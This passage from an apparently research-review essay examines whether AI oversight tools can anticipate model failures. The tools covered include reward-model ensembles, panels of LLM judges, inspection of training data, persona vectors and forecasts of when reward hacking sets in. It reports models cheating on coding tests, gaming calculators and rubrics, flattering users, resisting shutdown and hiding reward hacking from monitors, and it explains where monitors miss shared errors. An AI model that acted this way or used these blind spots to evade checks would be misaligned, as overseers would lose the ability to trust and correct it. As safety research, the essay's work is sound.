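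In a second audit, a small language model attempted 320 grade-school math problems 32 times each, and five reward models scored the attempts. On the 120 problems reserved for testing, selecting attempts by the five models' average score gave a correct one 10.0% of the time. The best single reward model reached 7.5%, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores exceeded 10.8%. No rule was reliably better or worse than the plain average. Averaging all five beat the typical single reward model by 2.8 percentage points, and the averaged scores overstated quality by less. Only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, so these differences rest on few correct answers.

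The two-anchor method has not yet worked outside simulation. Two reward models from different families, meant to serve as anchors, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one must therefore be a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts, which have no exact checker. On math problems, which do have one, Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error from 80 pairs of attempts. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the variance they were estimating was typically about 0.017. They would need around 100,000 pairs to reduce the allowance to the size of that variance.

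They also ran a small test of using disagreement to choose training data, which had not worked for Gleave and Irving. Over three training runs, choosing prompts by disagreement led to slightly higher scores than choosing them at random, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Judges from different developers

The reward models in most of these studies are small, and many had related training. An overseer with a larger budget could assemble judges from several AI companies. Kohli (2026) tested such a panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine language models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The judges decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct.

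The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong about 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong about fewer than one. The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs and right about 290 of them (90.9%). On the other 29, the judges agreed on the wrong answer, so an overseer who looked only for disagreement would have missed these errors.

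The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same error rates. Weighting the votes by accuracy or using other standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel across all the datasets Kohli tried. The result was similar when the judges chose the better of two answers, as a reward model does, and on that task the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones.

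Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that had divided the human labelers, where a "wrong" answer may be one that a large minority of people gave. Differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 6.8% of the gap in the main analysis and 13.5% in a finer one. But judges could still share a reasonable minority interpretation, which would count as a shared error only if the overseer agreed with the majority.

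Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong about a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of the agreement above chance could come from tempting wrong options that would attract even models with nothing in common, but the agreement is equally misleading to the overseer whatever caused it.

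Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. If that trend continues, replacing a panel's members with stronger models will reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to detect through disagreement. Shared errors also led models to overestimate the accuracy of weaker models they graded, because a grader marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake.

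### The case for better uncertainty estimates

Defenders of uncertainty estimates can accept all this and still argue that the estimates are worth having. Ensembles reduced reward hacking in every study that tried them for that purpose, and a method can be useful without catching every error. Several recent papers also try to improve the estimates or use them better.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for the same answer varied widely. They then changed reinforcement learning so that the penalty for moving away from the starting model was larger where the ten disagreed more. In 80 training runs of GPT-2 with the standard method, 29% produced a model worse than the starting one, compared with 5% with the new method. Average quality was about the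 same.

This is good evidence that taking disagreement into account makes training more reliable, but Banerjee and colleagues did not test for shared errors. Their theory assumes that every reward model's errors are centered on the true reward, which rules out a bias common to all ten. In the GPT-2 experiment, another reward model determined which answers counted as good, and it may have had the same biases. In their other experiments, a language model gave each answer a range of scores, and they defined the true reward as the middle of that range, so the scores could be uncertain but not systematically wrong.

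In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one reward model, instead of an ensemble, to predict a range for each score. They then use held-out labels to adjust the ranges until about 90% of the true scores fall inside. A wide range marks a score as unreliable. They compared methods on three datasets, testing each on the half of the test examples where its uncertainty was lowest. Their method explained 54%, 79% and 98% of the variation in the true scores, compared with 40%, 63% and 88% for an ordinary ensemble.

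Held-out labels are outside information, so this calibration can reveal an error that every member of an ensemble would share, but only for answers like those in the labeled data. Suppose 8% of the held-out answers are lists and the reward model overrates every one. The ranges could miss the true score for all the lists and still be right 92% of the time, meeting the 90% target. If reinforcement learning then made half of the answers lists, the ranges would be wrong at least half the time. Pan and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee for individual answers, but it holds only in the limit of unlimited data and if the predicted ranges converge to the correct ones. They acknowledge that a severe change in the answers during training could make the ranges unreliable. They leave wider tests with reinforcement learning to future work, so their published results don't test shared errors either.

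Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules Coste and colleagues compared are versions of a single formula:

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where r is the uncertain reward and β controls how cautious the result is. A very large β gives the average and a β near zero gives the lowest score. In between, the formula is close to the average minus a penalty for variance. This tells developers what they are assuming when they choose a rule. But if all five members give a bad answer 8, the formula returns 8 for every value of β. Hahami and colleagues say themselves that the result is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate that goes into it. Their paper is purely theoretical and contains no test of shared errors.

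The 2023 comparison of pretraining runs is still the closest to a direct test among the studies of reward models, because Eisenstein and colleagues looked at what the trained models wrote. A fuller test would collect answers written after reinforcement learning, select the ones on which the ensemble agrees, and have an independent source label them. If unanimous verdicts were wrong as often as in Kohli's panel, a sample of 100 would contain about nine mistakes. But if a shared error affected only one unanimous verdict in 1,000, a sample of that size would contain no example of it about 90% of the time, and training a model to maximize the ensemble's score might still produce answers that trigger the error.

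## Whether the feedback data shows in advance what a model will learn

An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share, so an overseer has to look for such errors elsewhere. It can inspect the feedback itself before training starts, but simple checks can miss a lot. For example, counting the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' preference data would not have shown that reward models would learn to favor lists. Researchers have since tried better ways to inspect feedback, some using only the data and others also using the model that is about to be trained on it.

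### What a dataset can measure

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its labelers express. A set of comparisons can measure a preference only if the two answers in a pair sometimes differ in the relevant way. If both answers in every pair reflect the same values, whether secular or traditional, no number of labels will show which values the labelers favor. A reward model trained on those labels will still score secular and traditional answers, but the scores will depend on something other than the feedback.

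Listing the measurable preferences therefore tests coverage. An overseer needs only the answers to do this, so they can do it before paying for any labels. If the answers never differ in some important way, the overseer can generate more varied ones.

To find the differences automatically, Movva and colleagues convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a few features, in this case about four out of 32. A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and describes how the answers differ, for example in their use of emojis. The researchers keep a description only if it also fits pairs that the language model wasn't shown.

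What the feedback data covered depended heavily on how researchers had generated the answers. For two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, researchers gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. For Community Alignment, researchers asked a single model for four answers with diverse values. Those answers differed more in content, such as whether they discussed environmental issues.

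A dataset can pass this test and still not specify the goal. If the more accurate answer in every pair is also the longer one, accuracy and length both vary, but the labels don't show which of them people preferred. If people compared clips from CoinRun's training levels, a sparse autoencoder might combine reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end into a single feature, and the overseer would have to notice that the feature's description could refer to either.

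### What the labelers preferred

Movva and colleagues then estimate which features predict the labels, using the formula

P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is how much more strongly the first answer shows a feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ converts any number into a probability. The weight β is the feature's effect among pairs with the same difference in length.

In data from LMArena, a public site where people vote on answers from different language models, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often produced something unsafe. Developers often mix such data with datasets like HH-RLHF, whose labelers had the opposite preference and voted against answers that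 went along with violent or illegal requests.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena data to see what a model would learn from the votes. It chose the right answer to only 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard benchmark, where random guessing would score 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tasks. An overseer could have found and corrected this problem before training.

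The votes against refusals are a case of misspecification, which is easier to detect because the labels contain the unwanted preference. Community Alignment has a subtler case, in which answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although three quarters of the labelers described themselves as center or left-leaning. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that the remarks about sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. "Avoid irrelevant remarks about sustainability" and "avoid sustainability" both fit these votes, but they call for different answers when somebody asks how to cut their household's emissions. The regression can't predict which of the two a model will learn, but the overseer can use it to decide what kind of question to add.

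The features also miss part of what a reward model can use. Their improvement over chance in predicting labels was about two thirds as large as a reward model's. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. The method would therefore probably not show whether labelers reward convincing mistakes in mathematics.

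### A wrong lesson from 250 correct answers

Inspecting labels for bad preferences won't help if every example is correct. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open language model with public training data. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly replied that he didn't.

They traced this answer to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to challenge false assumptions. About 250 of the prompts ask when somebody invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example answers correct the mistake. These examples fit the rules "reject false claims about inventors" and "reject any claim phrased as *When did X invent Y?*" equally well.

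Murray and colleagues use a tool that works backward from a bad answer. A language model first describes the features of every prompt and answer in the training data. The tool then finds the 1,000 answer descriptions closest to the bad answer's flaw and counts which features the matching prompts share. In one case, it linked unrequested code to formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

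Since a correlation in the data might not be the cause, they also trained new models with different numbers of the false-invention examples. Some training sets also included added examples in which the model accepts a true claim about an inventor. Models trained on fewer false-invention examples, or on more true-claim examples, rejected fewer true claims and still rejected over 90% of false ones. The added examples serve the same purpose as training levels with the coin out of place.

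Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts also made models less likely to reject true claims, so the 250 examples about inventions weren't the only cause. An overseer who checked only those examples would have missed part of it. The experiments covered training on example answers but not full reinforcement learning, although the original Tülu 3 still rejected true claims after that stage.

This is strong evidence that the cause was in the data, but the researchers already knew which behavior they were trying to explain. Tülu 3's set of about 940,000 example answers must contain a vast number of accidental correlations, most of them harmless. An overseer examining the answers before training would have to guess which correlations the model will act on.

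People seem to be poor at guessing what a model will learn from a dataset. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that look fairly ordinary but change a model's behavior in an unrelated area. For example, after training on one set of answers to everyday questions, a model responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. Twenty-one machine learning researchers read some of the datasets and chose the likely side effect of each from a list of eight. In 63% of cases, they chose a behavior that the dataset did cause. Random guesses would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the listed behaviors.

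OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same task. When it didn't name the intended behavior, it usually answered that the model would resist being shut down, which was correct for 67% of the datasets. Counting only the behavior each dataset was designed to cause, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for chance. The search had favored datasets with surprising effects, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict.

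Ye and colleagues found that 72% of the datasets caused the intended behavior in all five other models they tried. Much of the information about what a model will learn is therefore in the data, even if people can't see it. The rest depends on the model. For example, the same chats about cheese strengthened different values in models that had been given different documents beforehand.

### Adding the data's average to a model

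Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call the task of predicting unintended behavior before training Data2Behavior, and propose a method that uses the model itself. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers run the model on the new training examples, without training it, and average the activations at the end of each example:

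h = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

where hᵢ is the list of activations for example i at a given layer and n is the number of examples. They then ask the model a test question, such as what its favorite animal is, and add a multiple of this average to its activations a:

a′ = a + αh

If the model now names pandas more often, they predict that training on the data will have the same effect. For one model, making the prediction took about 450 seconds on a single processor, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for the training.

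The method was tested on data designed to give a model a preference without mentioning the preference. Neither a keyword search nor a language model reading the data found anything suspicious. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B gave each answer.

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
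| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. But the Reagan data made the model name Reagan almost every time, while an overseer would have expected it to have about as strong an effect as the panda data. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the prediction for pandas was 23.2% and the result was 63.4%.

The prediction for New York was in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also reduced that answer, to 0.8%, so the fall probably came more from the training process than from anything hidden in the examples. Adding an average imitates the content of the data but not everything training does to a model.

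The choice of α makes even the good predictions hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues reported the best result for values between 0 and 8 instead of fixing α beforehand. In their tests of unsafe answers, they reported the highest rate they found as the prediction, even where another value of α came closer to the real outcome. The model is unchanged at α = 0, so taking the highest rate can never predict a fall. The prediction also varies with α. With 32 examples from the Reagan data, it was 18.8% at α = 1 and 21.4% at α = 2, but only 3.2% at α = 3, because large values make the model produce repetitive nonsense. A fairer test would choose α on some datasets and use the same value on others. Without such a test, the results give stronger evidence that the data contains a detectable signal than that anyone can predict the size of its effect.

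Every example in the test data was meant to produce the unwanted preference, and the researchers leave mixed data to future work. In an average of all Tülu 3's example answers, the 250 about inventions would contribute less than 0.03%. The method also adds the same numbers for every question, so it might make a model more argumentative in general, but it would poorly reproduce behavior learned for only one phrasing.

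### Comparing values inside the model

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) study what else changes when a developer deliberately trains a model on one value. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four open models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and tested each resulting model on all 66, using scenarios in which two values conflict.

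Let a be how often a model acts on some value before training and a′ how often it does so afterward. The effect is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a)/a otherwise

If training on honesty raised a model's support for fairness from 60% to 80%, it would close half of the remaining gap to 100%, so G would be 0.5. A drop from 60% to 30% would give −0.5.

One way to predict G uses persona vectors, which represent a trait as a direction in a model's activations. To make one for honesty, researchers collect prompts that each have an honest and a dishonest answer. They average the model's activations over the honest answers and subtract the average over the dishonest ones. Adding this vector to the model's activations should make the model more honest, and Liu and colleagues use the layer where this works best. They compare two values by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If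 the vectors for honesty and fairness point in nearly the same direction, training the model on one value should strengthen the other.

The best measures based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the real effects of training. Comparing embeddings of the values' written descriptions gave only 0.05. No similarity measure of this kind could exceed 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single score, while training on honesty, for example, may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty.

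The figure of 0.05 suggests that two values can have similar descriptions in a model specification but very different effects in training. But it comes from a simple embedding model, and a person or a strong language model might learn more from the same descriptions. Embeddings of example answers did considerably better than embeddings of descriptions, though not as well as activations.

Persona vectors can also help predict how reliably a model will keep to a whole set of values. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted text that violated those values into its responses. Models whose six vectors were more alike tended to return to their values more reliably, with a rank correlation of 0.43. A developer could use the similarity of the vectors to compare drafts of a specification before training on any of them.

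The researchers built the vectors from generic examples, without using the data the models later trained on. The comparison can therefore indicate that honesty training may affect fairness, but it can't show whether the honesty examples in the training data all have the same phrasing.

### What such accuracy permits

If the similarities and the effects both followed normal distributions, a rank correlation of 0.45 would let a developer predict with about 65% accuracy which of two values will gain more from a given kind of training. The accuracy would be 52% for written descriptions and 86% at the ceiling. An accuracy of 65% is useful for deciding what to test first, but too low for deciding what to leave untested.

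Forecasts from the data have similar limits. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict whether training a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy. In their best system, a language model investigates the dataset and rates how coherently and broadly the data encourages bad behavior. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how prone the model being trained already is to it. In tests on models and datasets the system had not seen, where half of the cases involved a real increase, it classified 69.7% of cases correctly.

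Only about 22% of the original test cases involved an increase, which makes alarms less reliable. If the system is equally accurate on cases with and without an increase, then out of 1,000 cases it would catch about 153 of the 220 real problems and raise about 236 false alarms. Roughly 39% of its alarms would be right. When it raised no alarm, there would still be a problem 11% of the time, which is half the overall rate. A developer would therefore still have to test the trained model.

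GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance when Chen and colleagues just showed it examples from the data and asked for a probability. It scored 86% in the test with eight possible side effects, but there it knew that each dataset caused at least one of them. An overseer with a new dataset doesn't know whether anything will go wrong, and that seems harder to predict.

### Behaviors nobody thought to test

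Someone must also name the behavior before these methods can forecast it. Wang and colleagues found the preference for pandas by asking about favorite animals, and Liu and colleagues can predict changes only in values on their list. Chen and colleagues rate how broadly a dataset encourages bad behavior. They suggest that this rating could warn of unknown failures, but they have not tested this.

Ye and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic found, only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest. In their own study, they also had a language model read each dataset and suggest four possible side effects without a list to choose from. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four suggestions matched the behavior the dataset was designed to cause. The suggestions can at least give an overseer ideas for tests.

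A more systematic approach is to start with the differences in the data and work out what a model would learn from them. Movva and colleagues found the votes against refusals this way, without first proposing refusals as a feature. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach using features from inside the model that will be trained. They apply a sparse autoencoder to the model's activations and group related features. Then, for each type of prompt, they look for features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers more strongly than they do in the rest of the data.

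Bhalla and colleagues applied this to Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, and found that it rewarded several behaviors that nobody had intended. Some pairs rewarded complying with unsafe requests. Others rewarded flattery in answers to speculative physics questions, or extra web links in answers about sensitive topics. When they trained a model on Dolci, it refused fewer harmful requests on independent safety tests, flattered more when answering physics questions, and added more links, nearly all of them invented. Their general predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each feature changed (R² = 0.9). Their predictions about specific types of prompt, some of which made up only about 0.1% of the data, explained 58%.

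This is the best evidence so far that an overseer can find an unintended lesson before training without knowing what to look for. But the 90% and 58% figures come from prompts in Dolci itself, so they mostly show that the model learned what the labels rewarded in situations the labels covered. Only the safety tests clearly went beyond those situations. The method also depends on a difference between preferred and rejected answers. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, lists were equally common in both, so the method would predict no change in their use unless labelers had favored lists for some types of prompt and rejected them for others.

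## Whether the warnings predict later misbehavior

An overseer needs to forecast the behavior of a model that hasn't been trained yet, so researchers should fix a forecasting method and all its settings before training starts, then score its forecasts against what the trained model does. If they can still adjust a setting afterward, as Wang and colleagues could with their multiplier α, they will usually find a value that fits. They should also compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one did. A forecast that is no more accurate than this baseline adds little, even if it correlates well with the outcome.

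Methods also differ in what they predict. A reward model makes a label error when it ranks two answers differently from the overseer. Reward quality suffers when a model trained on those scores gives worse answers than it could have, by the overseer's standard. A trained model may also break its specification or do something harmful. Predicting one of these well doesn't show that a method can predict another. A label error about two equally good answers doesn't lower reward quality, a bot that replies with three haikus instead of one breaks a rule without hurting anybody, and a harmful action may break no written rule. Gleave and Irving's correlation of 0.36 concerned a reward model's errors, Zhang and colleagues looked for breaches of a specification by finished models, and Wang's and Liu's groups both predicted answers to test questions. None of them predicted harmful actions in use.

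### How often a warning is right

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 situations lead to misbehavior. A diagnostic gives a warning in 8 of those 10, and also in 99 of the 990 harmless ones.

| | Misbehavior | No misbehavior | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| No warning | 2 | 891 | 0.2% |

The diagnostic catches 80% of the problems and has a false alarm rate of only 10%, but about 12 out of 13 warnings are false alarms because only 1% of situations are problems. The warnings can still save a lot of work, because an overseer who checks only the 107 flagged situations out of 1,000 will find most of the problems. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge the diagnostic, since it is right 89.9% of the time and one that never gave a warning would be right 99% of the time.

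An overseer who lets a system act unchecked is relying on the 0.2% failure rate among cases without warnings. Optimization can raise that rate above the measured value, even if the diagnostic stays the same, by selecting for the failures it misses. Suppose the 1,000 cases are equally likely answers to a prompt, and the reward model mistakenly scores the two failures without warnings above any good answer. The developer discards every answer that triggers a warning and keeps the remaining one with the highest reward. If the developer draws a single unflagged answer, it will be a failure 0.2% of the time. The best of 100 unflagged answers will be a failure 20% of the time, and the best of 1,000 will be a failure 89% of the time.

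Reinforcement learning can do the same thing gradually. Penalizing the model for warnings may make this worse. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva note in *SimHack* (2026) that a model may learn to hide its reward hacking from a monitor instead of giving it up.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a measure that stopped tracking performance during training. The researchers trained a model on medical questions, scored its answers against lists of criteria, and compared this kind of score with a separate "gold" score on a harder set of health questions. Both rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the criteria score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. An overseer who checked at step 200 would have seen both scores improving.

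### Accurate reward models and the models they train

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it agrees with held-out preference labels. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied how well this accuracy predicts the quality of the language model that results. They trained ten reward models from the same starting model and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. They then let each reward model play the part of the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated

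(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

where J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting language model, π is the model optimized for the imperfect copy, and π* is the model optimized for the true reward. A result of 1 means that the copy's errors cost nothing.

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure when the language model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when it trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The more accurate of two reward models led to the better result roughly 83% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different results. How well a reward model's confidence matched its accuracy barely predicted the results, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

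Wen and colleagues also found ways to improve the test. For PPO, accuracy predicted more when the test compared excellent answers with middling ones, probably because training moves the model toward answers near the top. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to about 0.69. But all the errors in this study came from randomly reversed labels, so the results are weak evidence about systematic errors, such as the bias toward lists that Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models shared.

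A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better language model. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that small language models did best with moderately accurate reward models. The evaluators that judged the results were themselves only about 70% to 78% accurate, which makes the finding uncertain. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores a bad, a fair and an excellent answer 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them perfectly, but the scores differ too little for training to learn much from them.

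They call the spread of scores over the language model's likely answers the reward variance, V. They prove that the time the model needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), however accurate the scores are. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times as large.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, treating the scores from another reward model as the true scores. They built one of the reward models by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. The table compares it with two of the others.

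| Reward model | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on other models' answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True order, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the reward models, the true improvement after one pass through the data had a rank correlation of 0.71 with reward variance, 0.20 with accuracy on the language model's own answers, and −0.54 with accuracy on other models' answers. The artificial reward model accounts for some of this pattern. An average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation with true improvement than either alone, at 0.83.

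Slow improvement is a much milder problem than misbehavior, and Razin and colleagues note that accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking. But the same reward model can have a high variance for one language model and a low variance for another, so the better of two reward models can depend on which language model is being trained. Razin and colleagues prove this, and also found it in publicly available models. An overseer who tests only the feedback, or only the reward model trained on it, therefore misses part of what determines the result of training.

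Newer benchmarks have had mixed success at predicting later performance. *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but results in reinforcement learning also depend on whether the reward model and the language model come from the same family. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) predicts results after PPO better than two other benchmarks, but with a rank correlation of only 0.37. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons. Correct verdicts alone predicted later performance weakly, while a score that also required sound reasons correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96. If that holds up, overseers should check a reward model's reasons as well as its verdicts.

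Wen's and Razin's groups both used a reward model in place of human judgment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warned that results from such experiments might not transfer to real settings, partly because reward models resemble each other.

### A signal that rises along with the problem

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a link between disagreement in an ensemble and reward hacking. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-14B, an open language model, on preference labels, each with a different penalty (weak, medium or strong) for moving away from the original model. They then trained each copy further on grade-school math problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and separately checked whether the answers were correct.

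To measure hacking, they divide the current reward by its starting value, do the same for the share of correct answers, and subtract the second ratio from the first. They then add up this gap over the whole run, counting only the steps where it is positive.

| Penalty | Total hacking | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a cautious first stage makes reward hacking worse in the second. Their three results are very weak evidence for this, because three results can fall in only six orders, so even an unrelated quantity would rise with the penalty one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues recommend at least three runs per setting for future studies but report no repeat runs of their own.

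The gap is also hard to interpret. It was mostly negative, meaning that correct answers had grown faster than the reward. With the weakest penalty, it fell as low as −3 million. The formula can produce such a number if the model got nothing right at the start, because it then divides by almost zero. The totals in the table leave out the negative values, so they depend only on the minority of steps where the gap was positive.

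Even a clean version of this result wouldn't show that disagreement predicts later reward hacking. Sahoo and colleagues correlated disagreement with the gap over the same training steps, and they describe the correlations only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". Reward hacking may have led the model toward answers on which the reward models disagreed, in which case disagreement would rise with the hacking or after it. To show that disagreement rises first, they would have to predict later hacking from earlier disagreement, after accounting for the hacking already under way.

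### Signals that came first

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, ran this kind of test with a different signal. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against tests that it could cheat in three known ways. At regular intervals, they showed the model the same cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 5, and the signal was the share of solutions for which all three replies scored at least 4.

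The signal passed 35% around step 124, about 40 steps before the model began cheating in at least a quarter of its own attempts. It also improved on predictions made from the current rate of cheating alone. Among saved copies of the model that cheated less than 5% of the time, those with a low signal were cheating 5% of the time 20 steps later, while those with a high signal were cheating 37% of the time. This is much better evidence that the signal gives warning than a correlation between the signal and cheating at the same steps. However, Beigi and colleagues call the 35% threshold descriptive, so they had not set it in advance, and their questions covered the same cheats they had built into the tests.

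They then switched one copy to a correct reward. Its cheating fell from 40% of attempts to 3%, but the signal stayed around 73%, so it now badly overpredicted cheating. But when they brought back the flawed tests, the model was cheating in a quarter of its attempts after 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The signal seems to measure whether a model knows how to exploit a flaw, but whether the model does so depends on the feedback it is getting.

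Deng and colleagues forecast cheating before the training run begins. Their simulator, SimHack, gives each programming problem three probabilities, for a correct answer, a cheating answer and any other answer. At each simulated step it draws answers from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for every problem by amounts estimated from ten real training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They used it to predict when cheating would reach half of all answers in a 4-billion-parameter model, under eight training plans not used in the fitting.

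Deng and colleagues checked the predictions by carrying out each plan ten times. The predicted median step was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual medians was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of the same plan were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because the timing varied so much from run to run. How often a model cheated before training was a poor predictor, since a model that seldom cheated could discover a trick and then use it more and more. They also used the simulator to choose four ways of ordering the problems. In real training, these orders delayed widespread cheating by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

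SimHack does forecast later misbehavior, but it requires a known loophole, a reliable detector for it, and earlier runs on the same pool of problems. An overseer who has all of these already knows that the feedback is flawed, but can use SimHack to predict when exploiting the loophole will dominate the model's behavior.

OpenAI researchers have published the closest thing to a full test of forecasts for a major model, although it begins after training. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. AI graders counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in the replies, and the researchers used the rates to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, they registered their hypotheses and froze the forecasts before looking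 at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

On average, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66), although they were closer in 11 of the 20 categories. They were more accurate than forecasts based on prompts that OpenAI had selected because they caused trouble for earlier models (p = 0.047). The method was most useful where behavior changed, coming closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. An overseer cares most about these changes, but can't know beforehand which categories they will be in.

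The largest error was for calculator hacking, a kind of reward hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and real use, especially in how tools behaved. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

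The forecasts and the real rates came from the same AI graders. If the graders couldn't recognize some kind of failure, it would be missing from both figures, and the forecast would look accurate.

### Convincing safety assessments that are wrong

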